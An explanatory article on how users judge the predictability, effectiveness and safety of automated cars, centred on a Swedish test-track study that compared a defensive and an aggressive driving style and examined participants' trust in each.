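# Predictability and effectiveness in automated driving: why users judge a car's actions on both

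## Who uses automated cars and what they judge

An automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for part or all of a trip. Its users still judge its driving, and human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, separate these judgements into several qualities. Predictability is how well a user can tell in advance what the car will do and when. Perceived effectiveness is a user's judgement that the car completes the driving task well and without needless delay. Perceived safety is how safe the user feels. A car can do well on one of these qualities and badly on another. In a Swedish test-track experiment, participants judged one way of driving more effective in some situations and unpredictable in others.

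### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle industry standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The current standard, J3016, is its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. According to PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the person in the driver's seat is driving at levels up to 2, even with both feet off the pedals. From Level 3 up, that person is not driving while the feature is on. The levels describe features, not whole cars, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* makes explicit. One car may have a Level 2 feature for city streets and a Level 3 feature for motorway jams, and a driver who acts as though the wrong one were on makes a mode error.

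At Level 2 the car handles steering and speed together and the human supervises. The human must watch constantly, and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it (SAE, 2022). In a recent example, Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, the driver enters an address and the car follows the route through city streets and along motorways while the driver keeps watching the road. Bierenkoven reported in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected owners in California would get early access in December 2026 and the rest of the United States in spring 2027. Mercedes markets the system as "Level 2++", which is not a level in J3016. Level 2 is now ordinary equipment. In China, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars had it by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

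At Level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the human may look away but must take over on request. China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, and one of them, the Arcfox AlphaS, had covered more than 150,000 km in a Beijing pilot fleet by 16 October 2026, Xinhua reported. The AlphaS may drive itself only in a single lane at up to 80 km/h, and the other model, the Deepal SL03, only in congestion at up to 50 km/h, each on a few named expressways, according to the Chinese technology-news report *首批L3级自动驾驶“证”规军，深蓝SL03汽车“小蓝灯”持证上岗* (IT之家, 2026). Private owners cannot yet use either system because the permits cover only company-run testing and operation, according to *智驾换考卷* (凯德印象, November 2026).

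Mercedes and BMW both sold Level 3 systems but have pulled back. Mercedes's Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system in the United States, worked only up to 40 mph and only in California and Nevada, WardsAuto reported. The company left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that being first with a technology does not guarantee that it meets customers' needs, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), and Mercedes now intends to go straight to Level 4 after 2030. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that BMW does not offer Level 3 on the facelifted 7 Series and cites weak demand. General Motors, by contrast, plans to introduce an eyes-off system, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026). Drive Pilot's problem was partly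 its effectiveness. It satisfied the German regulator, but it was most useful in crawling traffic, and owners used it too seldom to justify an option price of 5,000 to 9,000 euros.

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to take over. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes it in *Levels of Automation* as "system drives, you ride". Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs the best-known service. It had reached 14 cities by early September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Level 4 still has limits, and the most visible one for a Waymo rider is the edge of the service area. In late October the company was adding nearly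 250 square miles of coverage across five markets, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

### What each role asks of the car

A supervisor needs to predict the car's actions to correct them. Suppose a Level 2 car approaches a queue of stopped traffic at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. If the supervisor knows that this car normally starts to brake 80 metres from a queue, then a car that has not begun to brake at 70 metres has probably failed to detect the queue, and the supervisor has five seconds to act. A supervisor who does not know when the car normally brakes cannot tell whether it is braking late or not at all until little road is left.

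Supervising an automated car is hard even for someone who knows the car well. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, describe a paradox in Level 2 driving. The supervisor stays legally responsible, but having little to do makes them less vigilant and slower to react. In every automated trial in their driving simulator, the car steered without warning along a path that would hit a motorcyclist, and only the participant's own steering could prevent the crash.

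A Level 3 driver can ignore individual manoeuvres but needs to foresee the request to take over. Drive Pilot allowed ten seconds for this, according to EVMagz, and at 40 mph a car covers some 180 metres in that time. Experts interviewed by the Chinese economic newspaper 中国经济时报 for *L3落地提速 高阶智驾迎来商业化实测攻坚* (2026) said the central difficulty is that the system tends to request a takeover when the road is most complicated and the driver's attention is elsewhere.

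A passenger in a Level 4 taxi isn't responsible for correcting the car's driving, but predictability still matters for their mental and physical comfort. A passenger who sees a cyclist pull out can guess that the car will brake and prepare for it, while the same braking with no visible cause is unsettling. Effectiveness probably matters more to passengers than to supervisors, because a supervisor can press the accelerator when the car drives too cautiously, while a passenger has to wait.

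### Driving style and mental models

Users can see and feel how an automated car drives, but they cannot see the software that controls it. Its driving style is the way it habitually accelerates, brakes, positions itself and keeps its distance. Human drivers have styles too, and passengers know from experience what it is like to ride with a gentle or an impatient driver.

Users predict what a car will do from a mental model, a working idea of what it can do and how it decides. They build this model from the car's driving style, manuals, advertising and past trips. Suppose two people are in the same car as it approaches a lorry lying on its side. One stays relaxed, believing the car brakes for any obstacle, while the other reaches for the brake pedal, believing it brakes only for moving vehicles. Whatever the car does will surprise one of them. A designer therefore cannot establish how predictable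 a car is from its software alone.

Marketing can distort drivers' understanding of what a car can do. George and colleagues criticise companies that advertise "autonomous driving" while relying on drivers to intervene. They cite evaluations of commercial systems in which drivers often did not understand how well the system could react.

### Felt safety and measured safety

Measured safety is based on counts and physical quantities, such as crashes per million miles or the time gap to the vehicle ahead. Perceived safety is how safe people feel, which can be more or less safe than they are. A car that brakes late but with full control may frighten its passengers without putting them in danger. Passengers can also feel calm on a smooth ride in a car whose sensors are about to miss a pedestrian.

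Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, draw the same distinction between the objective probability of failure and perceived risk, which also depends on personal bias, earlier experience and media coverage. To try to change perceived risk, they gave 70 participants different information before showing them videos of automated cars. They told one group that self-driving cars had 9.1 accidents per million miles, against 4.1 for human drivers, though with less serious injuries. They told a second group about the safety benefits and gave a third no information about risk. The accident figures were material for the experiment and should not be applied to the robotaxis of 2026. Every participant watched one drive without errors and one in which the car failed, for instance by getting stuck at a construction zone.

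The car's performance on screen predicted trust, but the briefing did not. The authors conclude that trust may depend more on experience than on prior belief. Their design somewhat favoured that result. Each participant saw both the good and the bad drive, which made the test of performance sensitive. The briefings, however, divided the sample into three groups of roughly 23 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

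### Trust and the information behind it

Trust is broader than any of these judgements. In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Someone who knows exactly what a machine will do, or who has nothing to lose if it fails, does not need to trust it.

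Lee and See also asked what people base trust on, and distinguished three kinds of information about a system:

- Performance is what the system does, now and in the past, including how able and how reliable it is.
- Process is how the system works, and whether its way of working suits the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and for what use.

Perceived effectiveness belongs under performance. Lee and See also put predictability under performance, because a user can expect a machine that has behaved consistently to keep doing so. But its record covers only situations the user has already met. To predict what the car will do at an unfamiliar junction, the user also needs process information, meaning some understanding of how the car decides. Knowing a feature's purpose helps a little, since a driver who knows that engineers designed it for motorways will not expect much of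 it at a roundabout. So a user may have plenty of evidence that a car gets through traffic but very little basis for predicting what it will do next.

People's trust in an automated car should match what the car can do, which researchers call calibration. Avetisyan and colleagues note that people misuse unreliable systems when they trust them too much and leave reliable ones switched off when they trust them too little.

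### How researchers collect these judgements

Researchers usually measure users' judgements with rating scales. After each automated trial, George and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with statements such as "I felt safe in the automated vehicle during the driving task". Avetisyan and colleagues used seven-point scales for trust, perceived risk and 19 emotion words, including "confident", "anxious" and "lonely". Researchers can use these ratings to compare conditions and look for links to physical measurements. For example, George and colleagues found that the more a participant's steering force conflicted with the automation's, the less the participant felt that the car had understood their intentions.

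A single rating may have to cover a whole drive, so a bad second can be lost among several calm minutes. The choice of items on a rating scale can also affect the result. The perceived-risk scale that Avetisyan and colleagues used covers reliability, accident risk, uncertainty about performance and safety, so a car that is hard to predict will score as risky partly because the scale includes uncertainty. Some researchers also measure body signals, as Avetisyan and colleagues did with heart rate and the electrical conductance of the skin. These signals show arousal as it happens but not its cause, and pleasant excitement can look much like alarm.

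When participants think aloud, they say whatever comes to mind while the car drives. This gets closer to the cause of their judgements, because the researcher can match each remark to a particular manoeuvre. A remark such as "Why is it slowing down?" is direct evidence that the participant failed to predict the car's action, which a rating at the end of the trip might never reveal. But talking takes attention and may make people watch the car more closely than they otherwise would. In an interview afterwards, the researcher can ask for reasons and follow up vague answers, but participants are working from memory, and people readily give tidy explanations for reactions they did not understand at the time.

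The setting matters as much as the questions. In a simulator, a researcher can stage a near-collision with a motorcyclist eight times in a row without hurting anyone. But the simulator in the George study did not move. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and felt forces through the steering wheel, but they could not feel braking or cornering, which convey much of a car's driving style to a passenger. The paper presents its results as preliminary because its sample was small and uniform, with 24 students and researchers aged 23 to 36. Recorded videos are even less like a real ride. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, and people watching a video face little risk from the car.

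In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human drives a real car, and participants believe the car is automated or try to imagine that it is. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a screen. Participants feel real acceleration, and the car could hit real objects. Researchers can also study automation that nobody has built yet, and can have the driver use two contrasting styles on the same route, as the Swedish team did on its test track.

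The hidden driver is also the method's main weakness. No human repeats a manoeuvre exactly, so two participants in the same condition get slightly different rides. The driver usually knows which condition is running and may exaggerate it without meaning to. Because a skilled driver reads traffic as other humans do, participants may find the car easier to predict than real software, which can make errors that no person would make. Participants who suspect that a person is driving may judge that person's driving rather than an automated system. If they believe the car is driving itself, the researchers have deceived them and owe them an explanation afterwards. The method can reproduce a Level 4 passenger's ride quite faithfully, since the passenger has no controls to touch, but a supervisor's task is harder to stage because it would be unsafe to let the car really fail on a road or track.

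## A test-track experiment with a defensive and an aggressive car

The Swedish experiment grew out of a smaller study of in-car displays. In a project called HaTric, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology, Volvo Cars and the transport research institute VTI studied how an automated car should communicate with the people inside it. Ten people rode in a car with a hidden driver and tried three versions of its screen. Rydström, Karlsson and colleagues (2018), in *HaTric HMI for Automated Driving in Traffic*, found no significant difference in trust between the three. Participants' trust depended mainly on how the car drove. Ten people are too few to show that screens do not affect trust, but the finding led the team to test driving style by itself.

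They did so at AstaZero, a full-scale test track in western Sweden. Participants had no display to look at and no task to do. *Final Report A-0025 (HATRIC)* (Karlsson, Bligård and colleagues, 2017) first reported the results. *Exploring automated vehicle driving styles as a source of trust information* (Ekman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) then compared the two styles overall, and *Trust in what?* (Ekman, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same data one traffic situation at a time.

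### The participants, the car and the two styles

Ten men and eight women aged 20 to 55 took part, with a mean age of 36.7. The team recruited them through a participant database and a newspaper advertisement in the Gothenburg area. The only requirement was a driving licence.

Participants rode in a Volvo XC90 that looked ordinary from the front seats. An experienced test driver sat in the back with a second steering wheel, pedals and gear selector. The test leader introduced this person as a technician who would monitor and activate the system, and participants believed the car was fully self-driving.

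Before the experiment, the driver practised the two styles with feedback from an accelerometer. They differed in several respects at once:

| Property | Defensive style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.06 to 0.09 g | 0.11 to 0.23 g |
| Braking | 0.10 to 0.13 g | 0.17 to 0.32 g |
| Stopping | Keeps rolling where possible | Comes to a full stop |
| Gears | Highest possible, low revs | Most torque, high revs |
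| Lane position before a turn | Shows the turn early | Shows the turn late |
| Distance to other objects | Longer, ahead and to the side | Shorter, ahead and to the side |

One g is the acceleration of a falling object, 9.81 metres per second squared. The lightest braking in the aggressive style was harder than the heaviest in the defensive style, but 0.32 g is well short of an emergency stop. The team designed both styles to seem competent and skilled, so "aggressive" does not mean reckless here. Rydström and colleagues call the defensive style "eco-mode" and the aggressive style "sport-mode".

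### The seven situations

The course had a small city area with a 30 km/h limit and about 6 km of rural road with an 80 km/h limit. Each participant made two runs, one with each style, and the team balanced the order of the styles across men and women. A run took three laps. The first, on the rural road, let the participant get used to the car, and the other two each contained the same seven situations in the same order:

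1. **Traffic light.** The car braked from 80 km/h for a red light while another car joined the road ahead.
2. **Overtaking.** It accelerated to 80 km/h, caught up with that car and passed it.
3. **Roundabout.** It drove through at about 20 km/h.
4. **Zebra crossing.** It slowed from 30 km/h for a right turn and gave way to a waiting pedestrian.
5. **Barrier.** An automatic barrier started to close about 200 metres ahead, and the car slowed and waited for it to rise.
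6. **Cyclist.** It came up at 80 km/h behind a cyclist on the edge of a small road and passed.
7. **Oncoming car.** It met a car in the opposite lane, with both travelling at 80 km/h.

Right after each situation, the participant gave a trust score from 1 to 7 on a printed card and explained it aloud. After each run, the participant filled in a questionnaire and drew a "trust curve" showing how their trust had risen and fallen during the ride. They also marked the situations that had affected their trust most. The researchers later counted the rises and dips in each situation as positive and negative annotations. After the second run, they also interviewed the participant, using the curves as memory prompts.

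These methods differ in how soon after an event they measure trust. Ekman and colleagues describe the score as momentary trust, the curve as a reflection on one episode, and the interview as a recollection of the whole. They treat disagreements between the three as complementary information. That is reasonable, but it means that a claim about which car people trusted more can depend on the method.

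### Trust scores

Participants trusted both cars, but trusted the defensive one somewhat more. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Ekman, 2020) reports a median score of 6 for the defensive style and 5 for the aggressive one. On the questionnaire, the medians were 6 and 5.5. Both differences were significant at the 1 per cent level in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two results.

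The situations differed a good deal. In the table below, the interquartile range (IQR) is the spread of the middle half of the scores. The estimate comes from a generalized estimating equation, a regression for repeated scores by the same people. A negative estimate means the aggressive car scored lower than the defensive one after adjusting for the order of the two runs.

| Situation | Defensive median (IQR) | Aggressive median (IQR) | Estimate for aggressive style | p-value | Annotations on the trust curves |
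|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 6 (1) | 5 (1.75) | −1.49 | 0.0039 | More negative ones for the aggressive car |
| Overtaking | 5 (2) | 5 (3) | −0.22 | 0.5285 | Negative: 6 defensive, 7 aggressive |
| Roundabout | 6 (2) | 6 (2.5) | −0.74 | 0.2137 | More negative ones for the aggressive car |
| Zebra crossing | 6 (2) | 5 (1) | −0.62 | 0.1170 | Mostly negative, mixed for both cars |
| Barrier | 6.5 (1) | 6 (2) | −0.89 | 0.0256 | None |
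| Cyclist | 6 (1.75) | 5 (2) | −1.53 | 0.0066 | Mostly negative, but better for the defensive car |
| Oncoming car | 6 (2) | 6 (1) | +0.11 | 0.8240 | Negative: 2 defensive, 2 aggressive |

The estimates are not points on the seven-point scale. Ekman and colleagues do not state which link function they used, but the usual choice for ordered scores is the cumulative logit. If they used it, the estimate of −1.49 at the traffic light means that the aggressive car's odds of scoring above any given point were a little under a quarter of the defensive car's.

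Of the seven differences, those for the traffic light, the barrier and the cyclist are significant at the 5 per cent level. However, if the styles made no difference anywhere and the seven tests were independent, the probability of at least one such result would still be about 30 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 7 = 0.0071. The p-values for the traffic light (0.0039) and, narrowly, the cyclist (0.0066) are below this threshold, but the one for the barrier (0.0256) is not.

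A difference may still exist in the situations that missed the threshold. Six of the seven estimates are negative, and a sample of 18 people could easily be too small to detect a moderate effect at the roundabout or the zebra crossing. Still, the scores alone firmly support the defensive style only in the traffic light and cyclist situations.

The curves broadly agree with the scores. Participants made 41 annotations for the defensive car, 17 of them positive, and 42 for the aggressive car, 11 of them positive. Even the defensive car had more negative annotations than positive ones, despite a median score of 6 out of 7. This may be partly because a curve that starts high has little room to rise, so people tend to mark dips.

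### The effect of riding one style first

Ekman and colleagues also found that the order of the two runs had a significant effect at the traffic light (estimate 1.89, p = 0.0126), the roundabout (1.45, p = 0.0409) and the oncoming car (1.54, p = 0.0463). None of these effects would pass the corrected threshold, but all seven order estimates are positive, and the one at the traffic light is larger than the estimate for driving style. The positive estimates suggest that people who rode in the aggressive car first gave higher scores than those who rode in the defensive car first.

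Ekman and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that earlier experience of the car influences later trust. Some remarks fit this, since participants compared the second ride with the first. One said during a defensive run, "Now it feels a lot better because it drives more smoothly". Another found the aggressive ride more sudden than the earlier, defensive one. People may rate a gentle ride higher when they have just had a rough one than when they have nothing to compare it with.

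The other explanation is a chance difference between the people assigned to each order. With only 18 people divided between two orders, a few generous scorers in one group could raise its average. The model included order and style as separate effects but no interaction between them, so it did not test whether the gap between the styles differed between the orders.

### The traffic light and the cyclist

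Participants could see the traffic light from far down the road, so they had time to form an expectation of what the car should do and compare its behaviour with that. The defensive car braked gently, so it began to slow early. One participant described seeing the light from a distance and then feeling the car slow down, and said of the drive, "I was able to follow what was happening all the time." Participants criticised the aggressive car for acting late and giving late notice of what it was about to do.

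The cyclist was harder to predict. One participant pointed out that nobody knows what a cyclist will do, however good the car is. The defensive car began to pass earlier than the aggressive one and left more space, so its passengers knew sooner that it had a plan. Participants spoke of a "wobble distance", room for the cyclist to swerve without being hit. They described the aggressive car's pass as jerky and badly anticipated. The defensive style could therefore make up for some of the uncertainty in the situation by making the car's own actions clear.

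Participants also saw the early start and wide gap as consideration for the cyclist, so we cannot attribute the higher score to predictability alone. People might trust a car that leaves plenty of room even if they could not predict when it would pull out.

The barrier and the oncoming car were different because participants found them easy. At the barrier they relaxed, criticised details and discussed what might happen in other circumstances, and nobody marked it on a curve. Ekman and colleagues conclude that style had little effect on trust there, even though the scores differed at the 5 per cent level, and the correction for seven tests supports that conclusion. With the oncoming car, one participant "couldn't feel a difference". There was little difference to feel, because the styles differed mainly in how the car sped up, slowed down and placed itself, and it did little of that while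 driving straight ahead at a steady 80 km/h.

Ekman and colleagues see a risk in such easy stretches. A passenger who watches the car handle an undemanding task learns almost nothing about its limits and may come to trust it too much.

### The zebra crossing

At the zebra crossing, the defensive car's median score was 6 and the aggressive car's was 5, but the difference was not significant. When explaining their trust, however, participants favoured the aggressive car, mainly because it came to a complete stop for the pedestrian. The defensive car had a rule of avoiding a standstill, so it slowed and kept rolling if it could. One participant said that the aggressive car had "clearly stopped to allow the person to walk" and that this had increased their trust.

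After the pedestrian had crossed, the defensive car made a wide turn and went slightly over the centre line. Participants regarded this as a traffic violation and judged the car less favourably for it, although crossing the line has nothing to do with a gentle driving style.

Rydström and colleagues make the opposite point in their summary of the experiment. They write that participants preferred eco-mode in critical situations because it showed the car's intentions more clearly, for example by slowing early for a pedestrian. Both accounts can be true of the same encounter. The defensive car was clearer during the approach because it began to slow sooner, but the aggressive car was clearer at the end because a stationary car leaves no doubt that it is giving way. A score given just after the event covers both parts, while someone interviewed later may mainly recall the stop.

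The doctoral thesis *User trust here and now but not necessarily there and then* (Ekman, 2023) explains the results by saying that people trust a car for particular things. Participants trusted the defensive car more for driving through traffic as a whole, but several trusted the aggressive car more for stopping for a pedestrian. This explanation describes the pattern well, but it rests on what participants said. The scores do not show a preference for the aggressive car even when it stopped for a pedestrian.

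A designer doesn't have to choose between the two. In the 2020 licentiate thesis, Ekman describes a car that brakes softly for a pedestrian and then stops completely five metres away. The experiment didn't test that combination, because the car came to a full stop only when it braked harder.

### The overtaking

Overtaking received the lowest scores, with a median of 5 for each car. The aggressive car's overtaking scores also had the widest spread in the table. The view ahead was poor, and participants could not tell whether another vehicle was coming towards them from behind a crest.

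Most objections were to the decision to overtake at all. One participant found nothing odd in how the car passed but said that the situation itself had an effect and that they would not have overtaken there. The car overtook in both styles because the manoeuvre was part of the test plan. Neither style could restore the trust lost through this decision, and according to Ekman and colleagues, each made the feeling of risk worse in its own way. The aggressive car felt twitchy and unpredictable as it accelerated, while the defensive car took too long. One participant said the defensive car "drives sort of like a grandmother", disliked being in that lane, and doubted that slow and careful was the right way to pass another car.

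This is the clearest case in which gentle driving was also ineffective. A car that accelerates slowly stays longer in the lane used by oncoming traffic, so its passengers have a reason beyond impatience to object. They could follow the manoeuvre step by step, and some praised its calmness, but its predictability did not make it a good idea.

### Judgements of effectiveness

Participants criticized the defensive style even where they trusted it. One found it "a bit sluggish and a bit stupid" and wanted to feel some acceleration at on-ramps. Others thought it was too slow to set off after the barrier, or perhaps too proper at the roundabout. The aggressive car's sudden actions and jerky movements reminded participants of a novice driver. The defensive car could therefore seem safe and predictable but somewhat unintelligent, and hurrying did not automatically make the aggressive car seem more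 skilled.

In the abstract of the 2017 project report, Karlsson and colleagues write that participants generally trusted the defensive behaviour most, because it showed its intentions more clearly and so seemed more predictable. They add that participants assessed the aggressive behaviour as "the more effective" in some situations, "but in other situations as unpredictable".

That sentence places the two judgements in different situations, without naming the situations or giving the number of participants who held either view. It does not state that anyone rated the same action as both effective and unpredictable. *Popular Science Summary A-0025 (HATRIC)*, published by the Swedish traffic-safety research centre SAFER, repeats the statement and also places the judgements in different situations.

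Rydström and colleagues report that participants preferred the aggressive car in non-critical situations because it seemed more effective, for example when it took a narrow turn in the roundabout. The defensive car took a wider path, which some participants called unnecessary. On this account, the aggressive car did well when little was at stake and making progress mattered more, but people wanted early notice of what the car would do when someone could be hurt.

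The later analysis does not fully support that example. Both cars had a median trust score of 6 at the roundabout, and the estimate favoured the defensive car, but not significantly. The curves had more negative annotations for the aggressive car there. Ekman and colleagues list complaints that it took shortcuts, turned sharply and changed lane incorrectly. They conclude that the defensive car drove through the roundabout more as participants expected.

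Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between preference and trust. A passenger can like the direct line through a roundabout without trusting the car any more for taking it. Some people may also have seen an efficient turn where others saw a shortcut. If so, the roundabout is the closest example of a single action that some people considered effective and others considered badly judged, but the published results do not link the two opinions to individual participants.

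The researchers did not publish a numerical rating of effectiveness that could settle the matter. The 2021 paper contains none, and neither do the accounts of the experiment in the HaTric final report and Ekman's two theses. The seven-point score measured trust. Ekman and Johansson (2018), in *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a set of lecture slides, list the eight statements in the questionnaire. Participants said how far they agreed that:

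- they understood how the car operated
- they had full confidence in its competence
- it was safe to ride in
- they could trust it
- it did what was best for them
- its driving behaviour felt predictable
- they would let a car like this drive by itself
- the experience would be better than driving on their own.

One of the statements is about predictability, but none is about effectiveness. The closest is about confidence in the car's competence, but a competent car can still be slow. The comparison of effectiveness therefore seems to rest on what participants said aloud and in interviews, and readers cannot tell how many of them found the aggressive car more effective.

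### Limits of the experiment

The sample was small, and everyone in it had a driving licence. Drivers know from practice where they would brake for a red light, so "unpredictable" may partly mean "not how I would do it". People who have never driven might judge the same actions differently. Each participant rode in both cars, which made the comparison more sensitive than one between two separate groups. It also made the contrast between the styles obvious, as participants' remarks about the earlier ride show.

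Participants knew that a closed track is safer than a road. Ekman acknowledges in the licentiate thesis that the enclosed site, the test leader and the operator may have raised trust in both cars, but argues that the difference in trust between the cars should be much the same in real traffic. That would follow if the track raised trust equally for both driving styles, but nobody has shown that it did. On a public road, passengers might worry that hard braking would cause a rear-end collision. They might also feel embarrassed if a defensive car held up the traffic behind it.

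Participants also had no journey to complete. Ekman notes in the doctoral thesis that the experiment consisted of a series of simulated tasks without a wider environment around them. This matters more for effectiveness than for predictability, because someone circling a test track has much less reason to mind a needless delay than someone with a train to catch. The experiment therefore probably understated the appeal of the faster car.

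Ekman also acknowledges that any hidden driver is inconsistent, though the practice runs with the accelerometer reduced this. The ranges in g define the two styles and are not measurements of how hard the car braked for each participant. Small departures could matter at particular places, and the defensive car's drift over the centre line shows how one detail can affect how people judge a whole style.

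The most serious limit for a designer is that the two styles differed in many properties at once. The defensive car braked more gently, started earlier, kept further away and avoided full stops. Its advantage with the cyclist could come from the early start, the extra space, the smoother acceleration or all of them. At the zebra crossing, the full stop helped the aggressive car, but its late, hard braking may have hurt it, so a single score for the style combines both effects. In 2020, Ekman recommended breaking driving behaviour down into individual properties and manoeuvres and studying how people perceive each.

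Other studies leave some doubt about how general the result is. *Driving Style* (2019) compared two driving behaviours in vehicles that really drove themselves, with separate groups of 22 and 21 people. It found no significant difference in trust between the two, although trust in both rose as the trials went on, and interviewees saw advantages and drawbacks in each. This does not refute the AstaZero result, because each person experienced only one behaviour, which made a small difference harder to detect, and the two behaviours were not the ones tested at AstaZero. *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust* (2023) cites the AstaZero experiment in support of the view that people tend to trust more careful automated cars, and the mixed evidence makes the word "tend" necessary.

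Participants rated how predictable the car felt and talked about being surprised or forewarned, but the team did not ask them before a manoeuvre what the car would do next. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people experienced the defensive car as more predictable, but it does not measure how often they could have predicted either car correctly.

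## What it means for a car's actions to be predictable

Participants at AstaZero called the aggressive car unpredictable in some situations, although its driver followed a fixed set of practised habits. Someone who knew those habits could have forecast most of what the car did, but the participants in the front seat did not know them. Predictability depends on both what a car does and what a particular person expects it to do, so a manoeuvre that is routine to the car's owner can startle a guest. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) likewise treats surprise in road traffic as dependent on a specific observer's expectations, so one event may surprise two observers to different degrees.

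### Consistency, reliability, understandability and transparency

A car that is consistent, meaning that it does the same thing whenever the circumstances are the same, can still surprise its passengers. If a car always stops before entering a roundabout, even an empty one, its owner will be used to it. A friend riding in it for the first time sees a clear road, expects the car to keep going, and lurches forward when it brakes. After a few roundabouts, the friend will expect the stop too. Experience does not always help, however, because the car may be responding to something its sensors detect but its passengers do not see. If a car slows whenever its camera detects a speed limit sign on a parallel slip road, a passenger who never notices the sign will think that the car slows at random.

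Reliability is how dependably the car does its job. A lane-keeping system that fails on the same bend every morning is unreliable there, but a commuter who knows the bend can predict the failure and take the wheel beforehand. A car can also be reliable but hard to predict. It might catch every motorway exit on its route but move into the exit lane sometimes two kilometres ahead and sometimes 300 metres ahead, so its passengers can't tell when it will change lane.

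People often understand an action only after it has happened. A passenger who feels the car brake hard and then sees a dog run out from behind a van understands the braking but could not have predicted it. Another passenger may know that the car always slows under a certain bridge without knowing why. People can predict an action from a familiar pattern alone, and understanding matters most when they have no such pattern.

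Transparency is how much a system reveals about its information and its workings. A dashboard display can show every vehicle and pedestrian the sensors have detected and still leave the driver unsure which of them the car will give way to. *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness* (Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, 2024) notes that more information makes a system seem more transparent to users but not necessarily easier to comprehend. Researchers also define transparency differently. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature on robots and found one definition of transparency as essentially the opposite of unpredictability, while others concerned understanding a robot's intent or receiving explanations from it.

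### Where expectations come from

Drivers who use an automated car for the first time expect it to drive as they do. Someone who normally lifts off the accelerator 200 metres before a red light will expect the car to slow at about that point. The same car can therefore seem to slow too late for a cautious driver and too early for a brisk one.

Traffic rules also create expectations, but mostly about what a car will do rather than when. Passengers expect a car to stop at a red light, but no rule sets how far from the light it should start to brake. Local custom fills some of these gaps. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) mention in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that drivers in Germany customarily let others merge onto a motorway, which may be less common elsewhere. A car that follows German custom could puzzle drivers in another country.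 Obeying the rules strictly can also surprise other drivers. Where most traffic does 90 km/h in an 80 km/h zone, the driver behind an automated car may not expect it to hold exactly 80.

Over time, experience with the particular car replaces these borrowed expectations. Dikmen (2017), in *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed Tesla owners in April and May 2016, a few months after the company released Autopilot, which combines steering and speed control. Of the Autopilot users, 62.4 per cent had experienced at least one unexpected or unusual behaviour. About three quarters of the 91 reported cases involved lane detection, such as the car trying to take an exit ramp. Participants stressed that it was important to learn when the system was likely to fail, and some suggested doing so partly by trial and error.

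The survey covered early software and an unusual group of owners. Of the 121 who completed it, 94 per cent were men and more than half called themselves expert computer users. Its failure rates do not apply to the cars of 2026, but it shows that even knowledgeable owners had to learn much of their car's behaviour by driving it.

### Surprisal

Information theory provides a way to put a number on a single unexpected action. Suppose a car approaches a green light. Its passenger thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will drive on, a 9 per cent chance that it will slow a little and a 1 per cent chance that it will brake hard. The surprisal of an action is the negative logarithm of the probability, p, that the person gave to it beforehand:

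surprisal = −log₂ p

With a base-2 logarithm, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. For this passenger, driving on has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, slowing a little has 3.5 bits, and hard braking has 6.6 bits.

Over many trips, the average surprisal depends on how often the car takes each action as well as on what the person expects. If q is the share of occasions on which the car takes an action, then

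average surprisal = −Σ q log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possible actions. A person can score badly here because the car's behaviour varies. If a car drives on at half of all green lights and slows at the other half, with no visible reason for the difference, even a passenger who knows these odds gets one bit of surprisal every time. Wrong expectations raise the score as well. A car that brakes hard at every green light is perfectly consistent, but it gives the passenger in the example 6.6 bits at the first one. Making a car more consistent removes the variation and does nothing by itself about the wrong expectations.

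Developers have used this idea to decide what information is worth giving to people. *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (2012) describes JamBayes, a traffic forecasting service. Commuters already know about the usual rush-hour queue, so the team wanted to alert them to traffic they would not expect. The software checked how likely each bottleneck's current state was under a model of users' expectations. The team approximated those expectations with basic congestion statistics instead of asking each user. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* uses models of surprise from cognitive science and neuroscience to detect surprising human behaviour in road traffic.

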